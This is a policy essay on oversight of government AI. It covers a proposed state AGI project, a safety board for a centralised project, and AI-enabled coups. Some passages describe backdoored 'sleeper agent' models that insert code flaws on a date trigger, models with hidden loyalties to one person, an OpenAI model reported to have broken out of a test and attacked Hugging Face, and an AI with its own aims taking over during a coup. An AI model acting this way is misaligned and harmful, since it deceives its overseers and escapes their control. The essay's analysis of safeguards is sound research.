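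A developer would still need someone to argue its side. Since 2015, the court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances. A similar lawyer could see the test results without passing them to the company, which would address most of the concern that a developer might learn how to train a model to fail the test.

Expiry dates force legislators to vote again, but a useful power may lapse in the middle of a crisis. They help only if legislators know what they are renewing. Congress extended the provision behind the phone-records programme in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know how the NSA was using it. After the programme leaked, Congress restricted it, and in 2020 it let the provision lapse. An expiry date would therefore do most good if the statistics were due a few months before it.

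None of the four would have done much to explain what happened at Minab. The proposals in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, would help more. The paper recommends that agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, that whistleblowers in secret programmes be free to speak to Congress, and that GAO get more capacity to audit AI in national security. A log could show what Maven recommended, which data it used and who approved the target. Such a log would be a prime target for spies, and keeping one could slow the adoption of new systems, a drawback that Forethought takes seriously. But software produces records almost automatically, and the Senate defence bill would already require systems to keep data on how they select targets.

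All of these depend on officials agreeing to release what they hold. Guariglia therefore asked Congress to set classification rules by statute instead of leaving them to executive orders. Presidents have long claimed authority over classification as commander-in-chief, and the *Egan* opinion gives them some support. But Congress has legislated on secrecy before, when it defined restricted data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

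## Scenario studies of a state-run AI project and of power seized with AI

The reforms before Congress assume that companies build frontier models and agencies buy or test them. Since 2024 several writers have asked what would happen if the government built the models itself, or if a leader used them to take power. Neither has happened, so these writers use scenarios, in which they state their assumptions, follow what people could do at each step, and look for a safeguard that would stop them.

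Scenarios can't show how often something happens, because there are no past cases to count. Guessing a probability for each step helps little. Suppose a seizure of power takes five steps, each with a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of completing all five is about 17% (0.7⁵). It would be about 3% at 50% per step and about 59% at 90%, and nobody can yet say which guess is closest. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same end. Readers can at least check the scenarios' dated forecasts later.

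### The case for a government project

The best-known case for a state project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. The laboratories might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that worked for the Pentagon as Boeing does, though he didn't expect the government to nationalise them outright. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

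Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its models. Theft would also wipe out the American lead over China, which he wanted partly so that developers could delay a dangerous training run without falling behind. His third reason was that he didn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which he expected to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He put more trust in courts, constitutional checks and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these had lasted for centuries.

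That is an argument for civilian control. It has much less to do with oversight, since Aschenbrenner mentions Congress mainly as a source of money and refers only briefly to checks and balances.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, focused on personnel security. Researchers told Gladstone that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If so, guarding the computers would not be enough to prevent leaks. Gladstone proposed intense vetting, continuous monitoring of staff, inspection of their personal phones, and an executive order to let laboratories dismiss people who failed the checks.

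Gladstone conceded that this would slow research and meet constitutional obstacles. It would also mean losing talented researchers. A senior researcher estimated that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and Gladstone warned that China puts pressure on ethnic Chinese researchers, including some US citizens, through their relatives. Most of Gladstone's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how common such cases are. Vetting on this scale would let security officials decide who may work on frontier AI.

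Belfield (2024) preferred a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. He argued that it would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one state or one technology giant. With more partners, more people could object, though allied intelligence services already share secrets that their parliaments never see. Belfield also assumed that progress would keep requiring vastly more computing power, and acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

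### The forecast so far, and the objections

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that most of the technical forecasts it examined from Aschenbrenner were holding up by 21 May 2026, but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create a state-run project. Aschenbrenner's deadline for these events is still a year or two away, but Congress has not yet funded even the Pentagon's $46 billion request for data centres and chips.

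The government has gained influence over AI development without owning any of it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described a White House intervention over Anthropic's Mythos model that rested on no specific legal authority and no fixed threshold. Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. In the 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that officials stopped the company from giving more partners access to the model.

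A crisis could still produce something closer to a state project. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, said in a June 2026 podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that the plan refers indirectly to the military commandeering the country's data centres in a national emergency. He doubts that the government would seize the laboratories, because the government and the laboratories depend on each other.

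*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, questions the comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb. It argues that governments would fight to keep everyone else from having AGI if it were a single all-purpose weapon, but that if it is a general input to thousands of products, they can protect their military uses without controlling the whole industry. The second description better fits how AI is used in 2026, since agencies and ordinary businesses use many of the same models. But the restrictions on Mythos show that officials will treat some general-purpose products partly as weapons.

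Secrecy could also make a state project less safe. Leicht cites an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, were asked to evaluate what had gone wrong. In a classified project, such groups might never hear of the accident, and researchers elsewhere could not learn from it.

Better management would do less to address the objection about power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that merging the Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would remove rival developers that can check one another. They were unsure whether a merger would even make models harder to steal.

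### A board for a centralised project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumed that the government had already put all AGI development under its direct control, that AGI might arrive within the decade, and that nobody yet knew how to make smarter-than-human systems behave as intended. She took no position on whether the government should start such a project, but she thought one advantage of a single project is that it could pause for safety without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

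Her main safeguard is a civilian-led board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to stop the work. The project would need the board's approval before training a large model, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the project wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. For each approval, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step would keep the risk below a limit set by the board. Approval would take a supermajority, so the burden of proof would fall on the technical team.

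She suggested appointing members much as presidents appoint the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Three members of the president's party could win a simple majority on such a board. A two-thirds rule would require four votes, and therefore someone from outside the party. (Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the supermajority should be.)

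Much would depend on whether the president could dismiss members. In 2025 Trump removed three members of the privacy board and one member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of her models. If approval required a set share of all five seats, dismissals would make it harder to get, but if only sitting members counted, a president could dismiss the opponents and win the vote.

Other safeguards deal with what the board and outside inspectors would know:

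| Safeguard | How it would work | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Technical teams report on a schedule, after set increases in computing, and when a listed dangerous ability appears | Board, chosen executive officials, internal auditors |
| Emergency halt | Any technical employee can stop a training run; a longer pause needs senior approval | Board makes the final decision |
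| Dissent channel | Experts outside the employee's chain of command review a complaint; a representative can keep the employee anonymous | Review panel, then an appeal |
| Special inspector general | Staff who understand AI audit the project's safety work | Congress, if it receives the reports |

The urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's own teams, possibly over a network run by the NSA, but not directly to Congress. The channel is modeled on a Cold War alert system that, in its first year, cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It would therefore help civilian control by the president more than oversight by Congress.

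Hastings-Woodhouse limited the board to technical safety so that it wouldn't become too powerful. Other officials would still decide how to use the models. Her study doesn't cover the concentration of power, except to ask that a separate division plan for internal power grabs. A model that reliably obeyed one person but had no other faults might therefore pass every test the board set.

### Why leaders might need fewer people

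Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined that danger for Forethought. The argument of *AI-enabled coups* runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running.
2. Some of them may refuse or expose the plan, and leaders who expect this may never try.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do most of these people's work.
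4. It would obey whoever controlled it unless its developers had built in limits.
5. A leader who controlled enough of it would need few human helpers, and the threat of refusal would fade.

The number of people a plot requires can greatly affect the chance that someone refuses or reports it. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is about two in a billion with 2,000 participants and 82% with 20. The real difference is smaller because people influence one another, plotters choose loyal helpers, and a coup can succeed despite some refusals.

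History supports the claim that soldiers' refusal matters. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament. But soldiers can't be relied on to refuse, and Kuehn and Croissant's data suggest that obedient armies are more likely to help elected leaders dismantle democracy. Replacing soldiers with machines changes less if the soldiers would have obeyed anyway.

Some evidence already suggests that AI can replace military staff. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution interview, Maven shrank targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. The figure appears to come from a 2024 Georgetown University study by Emelia Probasco, which compared an Army unit's performance in exercises with a targeting operation during the Iraq war. But choosing targets is office work, and nobody has shown that AI can arrest legislators, guard ministries or keep a hostile city supplied.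 Ball expected robots to master dexterous handling within about eight months, which would be early 2027, but a government would still have to manufacture and maintain a robot force, and its engineers could object.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it, which is a broader reason for doubt. Maven's rapid spread is a counterexample in one part of the military. Replacing most of a state's soldiers and officials is a far larger task, and it depends on capabilities AI does not yet have.

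It is also unclear whether AI systems would obey. Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, so an AI system might refuse an order that a frightened conscript would follow. However, a leader with access to the training process could remove that refusal. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that an AI system with its own aims could take over during a coup, because the plotters would rely on AI to seize power and have few people left to control it. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it also increases the harm a reckless plotter could do.

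### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves a particular person. A company's chief executive, a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service might train a model to have one. Davidson and his colleagues worried most about AI doing much of the work of building AI, because a model with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to its successors, including those sold to the military.

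Parts of this are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a date is a simple trigger. A model with a useful political loyalty would have to recognise the right moment to act in unfamiliar circumstances and conceal the loyalty until then, and no public evidence shows that anyone has built such a model.

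OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs that AI is accelerating its own development, which gives some support to the premise about AI building AI. This does not mean people have stopped checking the code and data that go into new models, but the danger grows as those checks become less thorough.

Auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective in an AI model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its weights or training data. Inspectors of a secret project would need the fuller access that the other three teams had, and the project's leaders would have the most reason to refuse it.

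### Exclusive access and Ball's warning

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. If a project is three months ahead of its rivals and its AI makes research ten times faster, then before they catch up it could make progress that would previously have taken 30 months. Davidson and his colleagues feared that the project's leaders might use such a lead for cyberattacks, new weapons or political strategy that nobody outside could match.

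Restricted access is the premise with the clearest evidence from 2026, but the restriction was mild. The June list of approved users for Anthropic's latest models included only about 100 American companies and agencies (Evans, 2026). These organisations had a head start of a few weeks and OpenAI had a competing model, so they were far from being a small group with a monopoly.

Commercial pressure works against a longer restriction. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that developers have only a few months after release to recover their costs before rivals catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved customers. This argument is convincing for private companies, but a state project that Congress paid for would not need the customers.

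Leicht thinks a lockdown could last even though the government lost most of its controls on encryption. Advanced AI depends on chips and large data centres, which officials can watch. Officials could also use the best models to monitor everyone else's, though this is still a prediction.

Ball's warning about intelligence agencies applies even without a coup. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the NSA is "quite excellent" at cyber work, but he objected to letting intelligence agencies run model testing mostly in secret, because the public might not know what the best models can do or that officials had restricted them. He thought a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective" under any president.

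Ball also expected a closed process to produce worse decisions because it would lose most of the help that outsiders provide. He compared society to a computer with many processors working on the same problem, and said that researchers and others had made reasonable progress in public since 2023 on how to handle dangerous models. He described the new system as the work of 20 people, 15 of whom lacked much background in AI, though he seems to have meant the numbers loosely.

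Ball was about to join OpenAI, which gains from releasing models early, but he had criticised the June order when Trump signed it. His fear for civil liberties is about what might happen, and he cited reports that the NSA had respected Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. His point about decisions has more support, since the June order to Anthropic depended on nationality checks that the company could not carry out effectively.

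### Limits on leaders and on models

Davidson and his colleagues recommended that governments avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If one exists, they wanted several independent groups to have access to its best models, and both Congress and the executive to have experts who understand those models. They also wanted developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and to disclose what the models can do and how the developers use their computing power. Leicht would add stronger whistleblower protection and an investigator with subpoena power to examine AI accidents. He also hopes that independent evaluators can become better than the NSA at testing models, which would undercut the argument that only an intelligence agency has the skill to do it.

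The D.C. Circuit's September ruling complicates the proposal that models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Under the ruling, a developer that trained its models to refuse on its own initiative could risk a designation like Anthropic's. The Pentagon could solve this problem by requiring the refusal in its contracts.

Buying military AI from several companies is easier, and NSPM-11 already directs agencies to use more than one supplier. But using several suppliers would not stop a leader who commanded all the systems. Davidson and his colleagues therefore proposed that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In the United States, that limit would conflict with the president's authority as commander-in-chief, on which civilian control of the military depends. Military AI could instead follow the president's lawful orders and refuse to act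 against Congress or the courts, but someone would have to define in advance which orders are lawful.
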